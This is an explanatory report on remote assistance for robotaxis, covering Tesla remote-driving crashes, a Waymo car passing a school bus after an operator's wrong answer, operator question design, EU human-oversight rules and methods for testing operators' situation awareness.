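Tesla has reported three robotaxi crashes while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* uses Tesla's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to describe the crashes.

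| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not go forward, and its safety monitor asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, went up the kerb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site. | 9 mph |
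| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While the remote driver was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. | 2 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither Austin car was carrying passengers. The Houston crash injured nobody.

We don't know from the public reports what the drivers saw, so we can't tell whether these were awareness errors. The driver in the first crash may not have had the fence in view, may have misjudged its distance, or may have seen it clearly and pressed the wrong pedal. Tesla did not give Senator Markey any latency figures either. If the delay were the illustrative 250 milliseconds each way, the cars in Austin would have moved 1.8 and 2.0 metres before a command took effect, which is enough to matter beside a fence. The car in Houston would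 have moved only 45 centimetres, so latency is less likely to explain that crash. If grass hid the stump, a person in the driver's seat might have hit it too.

Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators drive, so the three crashes could have come from 50 interventions or 50,000. Still, the cases show that a limit of 10 mph does not prevent crashes, although it probably made these milder.

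Both cars in Austin had someone on board who may have had a better view than the remote driver. Requiring the remote driver to ask that person "What is on your left?" before turning would take a few seconds and would not depend on the cameras.

Waymo, which runs a larger robotaxi service, told Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had not used remote driving. Instead, specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. At the time of the letter, Waymo had never used this outside training.

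### Answering instead of driving

In remote assistance, the operator guides the car without having to steer it over delayed video. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), its operators see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3-D drawing of what the car has detected, and they can rewind recordings. The car usually sends the operator a question, such as which lane some oddly placed cones at a construction site are meant to close. In harder cases, the operator can tell the car to use a certain lane or suggest a path. Motional's cars instead stop and propose a plan, which the operator can approve or replace, according to the company's letter.

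The operator usually hasn't been following the robot's situation before its question arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 operators are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and that none of them watches a car continuously. Software passes each question to a free operator, who answers it and then waits for one from another car.

Operators can also receive many questions at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that answers took longer than usual. The cars waited, which is the safer way for such a system to fail, but a waiting car can block a junction.

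Markey's office published the companies' answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to say how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate how often the help is wrong. Most gave some figures for latency.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not stated |
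| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

Markey's office concludes that each company has set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a latency limit for remote assistance. It has since announced a bill that would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff.

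Waymo replies that the car stays in charge of driving, and that physical distance matters less than the route through the network. Its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office points out that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay to the Philippines, but the difference is small compared with the time a person needs to answer. If an operator in the US takes five seconds, the answer reaches the car 5.3 seconds after the camera took the picture, or 5.5 seconds if the operator is in the Philippines. In that time, a child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7.4 or 7.7 metres. For remote assistance, the total time from picture to answer matters much more than the network delay. Tesla is the exception because its operators sometimes drive the car, so every tenth of a second matters, but it gave no figure for its delay.

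### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a question about a school bus and got the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the sequence of events.

At about 7:55 a.m., the westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, with no physical divider between the two directions. Texas law required vehicles approaching from either direction to stop. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

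The empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes, and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car then passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none hit anyone.

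The car had correctly stopped before it asked its question. If no one had answered, it might well have stayed there until the bus retracted its stop arms.

### Why did the operator answer "No"?

The preliminary report does not say what was on the operator's screen, how long the operator took or what the operator was thinking. The table lists six explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence that would support it |
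|---|---|---|
| View | The stop arms and lights were hidden, too small or outside the chosen camera view. | A recording of the operator's screen |
| Delay | The picture dated from before the bus put out its arms, or had frozen. | Time stamps on the video that reached the operator |
| Wording | The operator was unsure which vehicle or which signals the question meant. | Other operators misreading the same question |
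| Other cars | Traffic passing the bus made it seem inactive. | More correct answers when researchers remove the passing cars from the recording |
| Rules | The operator thought that oncoming traffic did not have to stop. | Training records and an interview |
| Haste | The operator answered before looking properly, or pressed the wrong button. | The time between the question and the answer, and an immediate attempt to correct it |

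Markey's office suggests that the connection may have had high latency. A normal delay is an unlikely cause, because the Waymo car had already stopped and four other cars had passed the bus before the operator answered, so the picture would have had to be many seconds old. The office also asks whether the operator had a US driving licence. Waymo's operators in the Philippines hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. In any case, the question was about signals, and a person can see a stop arm without knowing the law. Not knowing the rules would matter only if the operator treated the question as "Does the car have to wait?"

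The question's wording is more suspect. It combines two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. "Active signals" could refer to the red lights, the stop arms or the turn indicators. If the screen did not mark the bus, "this" could have meant another vehicle.

The passing cars could have misled the operator. Four drivers behaved as if they did not have to stop for the bus. Three of them drove between the bus and the Waymo car and could have briefly blocked the camera's view of the stop arms. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so an operator who took only a quick look could have missed both the lights and the stop arms.

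Researchers could distinguish between several of these explanations with a replay experiment, sending the original pictures and question to, say, 100 operators who did not know the case. If only one answered "No", the mistake in January was probably an individual slip. If 30 did, something in the view or the wording was misleading people, and the researchers could change one feature at a time to find it.

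The result would also show what to correct. Waymo says in its letter that it measures operators by correctness and handling time, and that operators who make mistakes immediately lose their certification until they have had more training. This helps if the operator was careless. If the question was ambiguous, retraining one person leaves the same question for everyone else. Aurora says it uses its investigations of human error to look for changes to its tools and procedures as well, which is a better approach to a case like this.

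### Can the car reject bad advice?

Markey's office reports that all seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. In their letters, the companies describe a narrower protection than this. Motional says its car won't follow an approved plan if it detects an object in its path. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on out-of-date guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

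All of this works when the car can detect the danger itself. The car in Austin could have detected a child in its path, which may be why Waymo considers such a design safe. But it asked for help because it could not reliably determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. Passing the bus was illegal even with an empty road ahead, and it was dangerous because a child could have stepped out from in front of the bus.

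However, the car has some evidence of its own and should weigh the operator's answer against it. Suppose the car's software puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and operators answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 900, and operators wrongly answer "No" in 18. The signals are off in the other 100, and operators correctly answer "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, or almost 16 per cent. That error rate is far too high for a car to drive past a school bus on the basis of one answer.

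If the car asks a second operator and gets another "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to about 0.4 per cent. This assumes the two operators make mistakes independently, which they won't if both see the same misleading picture. The second operator should therefore get a different view or a short recording, and not see the first operator's answer.

### What the investigations have found since

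The Austin case was one of many in which Waymo cars passed school buses, but the earlier ones had a different cause. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, a software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The operator in Austin answered almost two months later, and this correction would not stop a car from acting on a wrong answer.

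Further incidents followed, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added one from 25 March 2026 to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

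Waymo says it has received no citations for school-bus violations since March 2026 (Chris Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). This is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation. The first incident in Waymo's recall report, in September 2025, did not lead to one.

The NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 at the earliest. It is also unclear how many of the other incidents involved an operator's answer. If several did, the way the cars ask questions will need as much attention as their driving software.

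### Wording the question

A quick answer is safe only if the operator has to look at the right thing to give it. The car can help by marking the object in the picture and asking about one visible fact at a time.

| Weak question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | One answer covers two facts | "Is the stop arm on the marked vehicle out or folded?" |
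| "Is the way clear?" | The operator has to guess which way and how far | "Is there anything in the shaded strip?" |
| "Approve this route?" | Agreeing takes no thought | "Which of these two routes avoids the closed lane?" |
| "Can I go?" | The operator has to decide without knowing what puzzled the car | "Is the police officer waving the car on or holding it back?" |

The answer buttons should name what the operator sees. An operator choosing between "Out" and "Folded" has to find the stop arm first, but could answer "No" after only a glance at the traffic. The specific answer also records what the operator believed, which a bare "No" does not. For the school bus, the car would ask separately about the red lights and drive on only if the arm was folded and the lights were off.

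Every question also needs a "Can't tell" button, which keeps the car waiting in a safe place or sends the question to someone with a better view. Operators may be reluctant to press it because they feel their job is to get the car moving. In one experiment, remote operators were more likely to intervene when the interface gave no alert, and the researchers concluded that clear feedback can reassure people that doing nothing is acceptable. A company that measures handling time shouldn't penalize operators for pressing "Can't tell".

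Wrongly answering "Folded" about a school bus's stop arm sends the car past children, whereas wrongly answering "Out" only makes it wait a little longer. The interface should therefore accept "Out" at once, but respond to "Folded" by stating the consequence ("The car will now pass the bus") and replaying two seconds of video of the stop arm. If the car asked for confirmation after every answer, operators would soon confirm without reading.

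It is better to show the car's estimate after the operator has answered. An operator who reads "Signals probably active" beforehand may just agree, which gives the car no new information. If the answer and the estimate conflict, the car should wait while a second operator looks.

Finally, each answer should include the time of the picture the operator based it on. A correct answer can become wrong within seconds, so the car should discard an answer that is too old or whose object has since changed. If the bus puts out its stop arm while the operator's answer, "Folded", is on its way, the car should stay where it is and ask again.

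## Testing whether operators are aware enough to oversee

Before its operators encounter a real school bus, a company can test whether they would notice the bus's stop arm. What the test should cover depends on the operators' tasks, which European law lists for some AI systems.

### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some AI in critical infrastructure and some safety components of products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must deliver such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and interpret the output correctly. Bauer Group's *Human Oversight*, a company compliance guide, also lists being able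 to override or disregard the output and to stop the system safely.

Each ability depends on knowledge that a test can check. The table uses the delivery robot as an example.

| Ability | What the operator has to know | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the limits and monitor | Whether the robot is behaving normally | Send a simulated robot towards the wrong address and time how long the operator takes to notice |
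| Remain aware of automation bias | When the robot's advice is doubtful | Have the robot recommend an unsafe crossing and see whether the operator accepts |
| Interpret the output | What a message or picture refers to | Blank the screen and ask why the robot is waiting |
| Override or disregard | The active mode, and what an override will change | Ask what the robot will do if the operator takes control now |
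| Stop safely | Where the robot would come to rest | Ask whether it would stop on the road or the pavement |

A test for automation bias has to include some bad automated advice, because operators who can define the bias on a questionnaire may still accept such advice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle human oversight requirements. An inspector can measure a robot's stopping distance without knowing who will supervise it, but a supervisor's understanding of the robot also depends on their training, their workload and how long they have been on shift. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no score that operators must reach.

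It also doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Under the same regulation, Article 14 won't apply directly to machinery, which includes many robots. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

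Those rules, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already cover remote supervision. According to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, autonomous mobile machinery must let a supervisor receive information about it remotely. It must also be able to perform its safety functions independently, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. This division of responsibility is sensible because the supervisor's information may be late or wrong.

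National law governs remote driving on public roads. Germany's ordinance on remote driving, in force since 1 December 2025, allows it in approved operating areas. A remote driver there needs to know everything about the traffic that a driver in the car would know, and also how delayed the video is.

### Freezing the simulation

In a freeze-probe test, the tester stops a simulation, blanks the screen and asks the operator about the situation. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends it as the best current method and gives detailed advice on running it. A test that follows this advice has six steps.

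1. Take the questions from the task analysis, covering perception, comprehension and projection, and decide which answers will count as right.
2. Give each operator three to five practice runs.
3. Start a realistic job in the simulator and let it run for at least three minutes.
4. Freeze it at a random moment, hide all the displays, and ask 10 to 15 questions within two minutes.
5. Resume the job and freeze it again three to six minutes later, with at least two or three freezes in each scenario.
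6. Compare the answers with the simulator's records, keeping the scores for different questions and levels separate.

An operator who is asked fifteen questions in two minutes has eight seconds for each, so should be able to answer by tapping a map or drawing an arrow. The tester might accept an arrow within 10 degrees of the camera's true direction. A 10-degree error may be tolerable on a wide pavement but not in rubble.

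One objection to SAGAT is that questioning operators while the screen is blank tests their memory. An operator may not remember that the battery is at 18 per cent, because the number is always on the display. SAGAT counts this as a gap in awareness, although the operator could normally look it up in half a second. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. This is good evidence against the suspicion that people score higher simply because they have better memories, but operators can still lose points for not memorising facts that they sensibly rely on the screen to show.

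Whether the tester should hide the screen depends on the question. An operator who is planning a detour will look up the battery level, so the tester can ask about it with the screen on and time the answer. But an operator who is sure that the camera faces forward won't check its direction, however clearly the screen shows it, so the tester should ask about that during a freeze, with the screen hidden.

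In 1995, Sarter and Woods objected that the questions may change what people know. Someone who has to say where the camera points at the first freeze will probably check it before the second. Endsley replies that none of the 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harms performance or workload found that it did. But people can perform just as well while paying attention to different things, so these results don't rule out a change in awareness. Testers can reduce the problem by varying the questions between freezes and analysing each operator's first answer about the camera separately.

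### Asking during the task

Testers can't freeze a real robot in traffic, but they can use the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks operators questions one at a time while they work, with the displays still visible. The operator first gets a signal that a question is waiting and can delay it until there is time to answer. The tester then records whether the answer is right and how long it took. An operator who answers "Which robot will reach a road first?" in two seconds probably knew already or knew where to look, while one who needs 12 seconds had to work it out.

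This method counts knowing where to find information as awareness, so it avoids the memory objection. However, the live questions can interfere with the work. Of the 15 studies in Endsley's meta-analysis that checked for interference, 6 found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload. Operators can also postpone a question until a quiet moment, so the test may miss the moments when they are least aware.

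Defenders of live questions say the questions can be used where freezing the task is not feasible, and one study in the construction industry found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. That is a good reason to use SPAM when there is no simulator. But SPAM is bad at detecting when an operator doesn't realize the camera is off-centre, an error that has caused a lot of trouble in remote operation. An operator who hears "Where is your camera pointing?" will look at the indicator, answer correctly and re-centre the camera. The question then prevents a likely accident, but the correct answer hides the operator's earlier lack of awareness.

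### What the 2021 meta-analysis found

Endsley also compared how well the two methods detect differences in awareness. She counted the studies in which a test showed a difference that theory predicted, for example between displays or levels of expertise.

| Measure | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected the expected difference | 85.5% of 152 | 64% |
| Average correlation with performance, leaving out clearly non-significant results | 0.46 | 0.41 |
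| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The first figure rose to 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with proper freezes, separate scores and enough participants. In many of the others, researchers froze the task only once or twice, asked questions only at the end, or combined all the answers into one score.

These numbers favour SAGAT, but there are reasons for caution. When a study fails to detect an expected difference, the expectation may have been wrong rather than the test. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find a difference. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by its inventor, although many other researchers carried out the underlying experiments.

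The correlations with performance are less trustworthy. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. With 24 participants, as in the typical paper, a correlation has to be at least 0.34 to be significant in a one-sided test, so leaving out the weaker results guarantees a high average. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers, for several measures of awareness, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

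Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test with 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. A paper that reports three independent tests like this has a 79 per cent chance of getting full marks.

This criticism is convincing, but it concerns the link between awareness and performance. Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate how well SAGAT detects differences in awareness. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also finds a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. A correlation of 0.29 means that awareness scores account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in performance, so a company that wants to know how aware its operators are and how well they work has to measure both.

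### Feeling aware and being aware

The cheapest method is to ask operators how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate their understanding of the situation, the demand it made on their attention, and the attention they had available. The usual formula is:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 3 and supply at 5. The score is 6 − (3 − 5) = 8. On a busier street the same operator might rate demand at 6, which lowers the score to 5 even though the rating for understanding hasn't changed. The formula therefore mixes awareness with workload. Operators also usually give their ratings after the job, and one who has just delivered a meal without trouble may remember understanding more than they did.

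In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report that SART predicts mission performance only weakly. Most studies that compared it with question-based tests found no significant correlation between the two. In one study, SART scores rose with people's confidence in their answers but fell with their accuracy.

Self-ratings do show how aware people feel, which affects what they do next. The operator who drove out of the rescue arena in 2002 would have given a high rating just before hitting the wall. A tester can measure this confidence by asking "How sure are you?" after each question in a freeze. Suppose 10 of 40 operators are wrong about where the camera is pointing, and 7 of those 10 are sure of their answer. The three who are unsure will probably check before driving, but the seven won't. Training might make the seven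 more careful, but a display that makes the camera's direction obvious would help all ten.

Green and colleagues accept well-tested self-ratings for systems that only have to maintain awareness, and recommend objective tests for systems meant to improve it. If the operator is supposed to catch the robot's mistakes, self-ratings are not enough in either case, because an operator who wrongly feels aware will see no reason to step in.

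### Scoring what operators say

Drury and colleagues compared the map-centred and video-centred displays using the LASSO technique, which is named after the five kinds of awareness it covers: location, activities, surroundings, status and overall mission. Researchers transcribe what operators say as they think aloud, divide the transcript into blocks that each cover one topic, and mark each block as positive, negative or neutral for each kind of awareness.

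Under the rules, these marks depend on what was really happening. An operator who says "I've been here before" gets a positive mark for location only if that is true, which the researchers check against video of the robot and a map of its path. An operator who says "not sure where the heck you are" after going down a dead end gets a negative mark. If operators say they can't move but don't say why, the mark for surroundings is neutral, because they may or may not have seen the obstacle.

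Two researchers independently scored the same two runs to check whether they applied the rules the same way. They agreed on 79 per cent of the marks, or 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This level of agreement is reasonable for judging unscripted speech, but too low to decide whether an individual operator passes. The researchers discussed their differences before scoring the remaining runs, but did not report whether they agreed more afterwards.

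Thinking aloud works without a simulator and can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. It misses whatever operators know but don't mention. Talkative operators also make more statements than quiet ones, and all operators have more problems to report when the robot keeps getting stuck. Thinking aloud is therefore best for finding faults in an early version of a display. A freeze-probe test can then measure how common each fault is.

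### Performance and signals from the body

Collisions and delivery times matter in themselves, but a planted event reveals more about awareness, because an operator can avoid a collision by luck. For example, the tester can hand over a simulated robot with its camera turned 45 degrees to the left and measure how far the operator drives before noticing. This shows whether a gap in awareness leads to a dangerous action, and the tester doesn't have to ask a question that would give the problem away. The method only works a few times with each operator, because people soon learn to expect tricks.

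Questions and planted events measure awareness at only a few moments, so researchers would like to estimate it continuously from physiological signals that don't interrupt the work. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared such signals with direct tests. Of the ten eye-tracking studies that used SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation between its scores and any eye measure. This is unsurprising, since people can look at a stop arm without understanding it.

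Brain signals might reveal more about understanding. Zhang and colleagues' review included three studies that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. All three found that EEG measures correlated positively with results on question-based tests. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined EEG in 29 people and fNIRS in 24; fNIRS uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2026) also study this problem in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals*.

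Bodily signals also change with workload and stress, so a reading that looks like lost awareness may come from an operator who is concentrating hard. Sensors need adjusting to each person, and eye trackers work less well in changing light. For now, a fleet operator could use eye tracking for modest purposes, such as a reminder that nobody has looked at robot 3 for ten minutes, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who is fit to supervise.

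### Comparing two displays

Suppose a company has a new display that shows the camera's direction more clearly. Green and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with the one it replaces, so the company tests 12 operators on each display. At the first freeze, each operator says where the camera points.

| Display | Right | Wrong | Percentage right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| New | 11 | 1 | 92% |

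The gap of 33 percentage points could have arisen by chance, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups. Six of the 24 operators were wrong. If the display made no difference and those six wrong answers were distributed at random among the 24 operators, one display or the other would have no more than one wrong answer 15.5 per cent of the time. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.155, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

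The new display may still be much better, but 12 operators per display are too few to tell. With 24 per display and the same percentages, p would be about 0.017. The company needs about 30 operators per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Having the same 12 people use both displays would not be enough either. Even if four of them were right only with the new display and none were right only with the old one, p would be 0.125.

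If researchers ask each operator about the camera at three freezes, one person's three answers are not independent, because someone who never looks at the indicator will probably be wrong each time. Treating all 36 answers per display as independent would give a misleadingly low p-value of 0.002 with the same percentages. Bakdash and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 10 of the 38 papers they re-examined. The extra answers are useful if the analysis accounts for who gave them.

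The company also has to choose its main questions before the test. If it asks 15 independent questions and the displays are equally good, the chance that at least one question will show a "significant" difference is up to 54 per cent. Anyone who picks out that question afterwards will be reporting a chance result. The task analysis supports choosing the camera question, because a wrong answer to it undermines the operator's knowledge of everything in the picture.

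Five of the 12 operators did not know where their camera pointed, which is alarming whatever the comparison between the displays shows. A p-value above 0.05 is not a reason to keep the old display. If the new one costs little and has no obvious drawbacks, the company could reasonably adopt it and keep testing.

### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do. Suppose operators take control of robots 1,000 times a year, and the camera is off-centre in 50 of those cases. At the error rates in the test, operators would misjudge the camera's direction about 21 times a year with the old display and about 4 times with the new one. If the company will accept only one such error a year, operators have to be right in 49 of the 50 cases, which makes the pass mark 98 per cent.

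The company would have to test many operators to show that they reach such a rate. The table shows how many it would need, all answering correctly, to be 95 per cent confident.

| Required rate of right answers | Operators who must all be right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |

Few companies can test 149 operators on one question. For an error this dangerous, changing the robot makes more sense, for example by limiting it to a very low speed while the camera is off-centre. Testers can then check whether operators understand why the robot is slow.

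Each critical question needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. If everyone answers 11 of the 12 questions correctly but nobody knows where the camera points, the average is still 92 per cent. The best group in Kenan and colleagues' experiment scored almost as high, but whether that is good enough depends on which answers were wrong. Averages over time can also hide failures. An operator who is fully aware for most of the shift may lose track whenever two alerts arrive together, so some of the freezes should come just after an alert.

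The recent experiments with paired operators, a robot swarm and eye tracking have made awareness tests more like the work of remote operators. But they used short sessions with simulated or recorded robots, so they can't show how aware a professional is several hours into a shift.

A company that provides remote assistance could test its operators by mixing recorded questions with known answers into the live ones. No vehicle would be waiting for the answer, so a mistake would do no harm. If 70 operators worked each of three daily shifts and each got one recorded question per shift, the company would collect 210 answers a day. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would have about four mistakes a day to study, along with the exact picture and wording that led to each one. The recorded questions would have to look like live ones, and operators should know that the company uses them, but not which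 ones they are.

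## Tracing an incident to its awareness error

After a robot has hit something, an investigator has to work out from logs, recordings and interviews what the operator knew at the time, and which gap in that knowledge came first. Blanking the screen and asking the operator where the camera points only works during the task. Endsley proposed a classification of awareness errors in 1995, and a year later she and Debra Jones applied it to aviation incidents.

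### Ten kinds of error

The classification divides each level of situation awareness by cause. In a Level 1 error, the operator lacks a fact, gets it wrong or forgets it. In a Level 2 error, the operator has the facts but misunderstands them. In a Level 3 error, the operator understands the current situation but wrongly predicts what will happen. The hospital examples in the table come from *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016). The robot examples are invented.

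| Level | Error | In a hospital | With a remote robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data unavailable | A handover may have left out that the infusion lines were full of concentrated adrenaline | No sensor faces backwards |
| 1 | Data hard to detect | Small print on a pump hid that it was set for a different drug | The camera angle appears in tiny digits |
| 1 | Data not observed | Staff moved a patient without a monitor, because fetching one took time | The operator never looks at the sonar map |
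| 1 | Data misperceived | Someone took a bag of starch solution for saline | The operator reads "robot 3" as "robot 8" |
| 1 | Data forgotten | The doctor may have heard about the adrenaline and forgotten it | The operator forgets having turned the camera |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | An anaesthetist did not connect a suction tube in the airway with the surgeon's stapler, which pinned it in place | The operator does not know that safe mode keeps a clearance |
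| 2 | Wrong mental model | Staff used an unfamiliar pump as if it were their usual kind and gave a large dose by accident | The operator expects the camera to centre itself, as on another robot |
| 2 | Over-reliance on defaults | A nurse prepared a painkiller at its usual strength, 50 times the strength ordered | The operator assumes the speed limit is at its normal setting |
| 3 | Poor mental model for prediction | A doctor saw an old scar on a patient's windpipe but did not foresee trouble inserting a breathing tube | The operator does not know what the robot does when the link fails |
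| 3 | Over-projection of a trend | An operation had gone smoothly until bone cement caused a sudden collapse | The operator expects a slowing car to keep slowing |

People with no mental model often notice that the readings make no sense and ask for help, but people with a wrong one get no such warning. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with a patient whose epidural anaesthetic was running into a vein. The person who connected it probably noticed nothing odd, and an anaesthetist discovered the mistake on an evening visit.

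### What two studies counted

Jones and Endsley classified the errors in 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme. They placed 76.3 per cent of the errors at Level 1, 20.3 per cent at Level 2 and 3.4 per cent at Level 3.

Schulz and colleagues used a similar German scheme, in which hospital staff anonymously report critical incidents and near misses. They reviewed 248 consecutive reports from 2013 to find 200 that concerned an individual hospital patient in anaesthesia or critical care. For each case, two experts independently identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug, or the failure to act. They then decided whether poor awareness had led to it and, if so, at which level. They found an awareness error in 163 of the 200 cases.

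| Level | Aviation, share of errors | Hospital, share of all 200 cases | Hospital, share of the 163 cases with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 38.0% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 31.5% | 38.7% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| No awareness error found | Not counted | 18.5% | Not counted |

Schulz and colleagues compare the aviation figures with the shares of all 200 cases, which makes perception errors look half as common in hospitals as in aviation. The last column is a fairer comparison because, like the aviation figures, it leaves out cases without an awareness error. The gap is then smaller but still large, with 76 per cent in aviation and 47 per cent in hospitals.

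### Why the proportions differ

Schulz and colleagues suggest that staffing and training are less standardized in hospitals than in airlines. Understanding and prediction depend on knowledge in long-term memory, so gaps in training should produce more errors at Levels 2 and 3. Schulz and colleagues also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, whereas an anaesthetist has to decide which information to seek. For example, the anaesthetist decides whether a patient needs a tube in an artery to measure blood pressure continuously.

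The second explanation works only if incidents are coded in a particular way. If an anaesthetist decides against the arterial tube and then misses a fall in blood pressure, one coder may record unavailable data, a Level 1 error. Another may record a wrong mental model, because the anaesthetist misjudged what the patient needed. Schulz and colleagues give this as an example of a hard case to classify. Their two experts agreed in 90 per cent of cases on whether there was an awareness error, but at first agreed on its level in only 67 per cent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, these results are 0.69 and 0.48.

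The hospital figure would match the aviation figure if 48 more of the 163 hospital cases were coded as Level 1. The experts initially disagreed about the level of roughly 50 cases, but it is unlikely that nearly all of those belonged at Level 1. Coding therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could explain a good part of it.

Another coding rule had the opposite effect, raising the share of Level 1 errors. When errors on several levels were connected, the German experts recorded only the most basic one. For example, if nobody attached an oxygen sensor and the doctor therefore failed to realise that the patient's oxygen was falling, the experts recorded the perception error but not the comprehension error. Without this rule, the hospital figure would have been even further from the aviation one.

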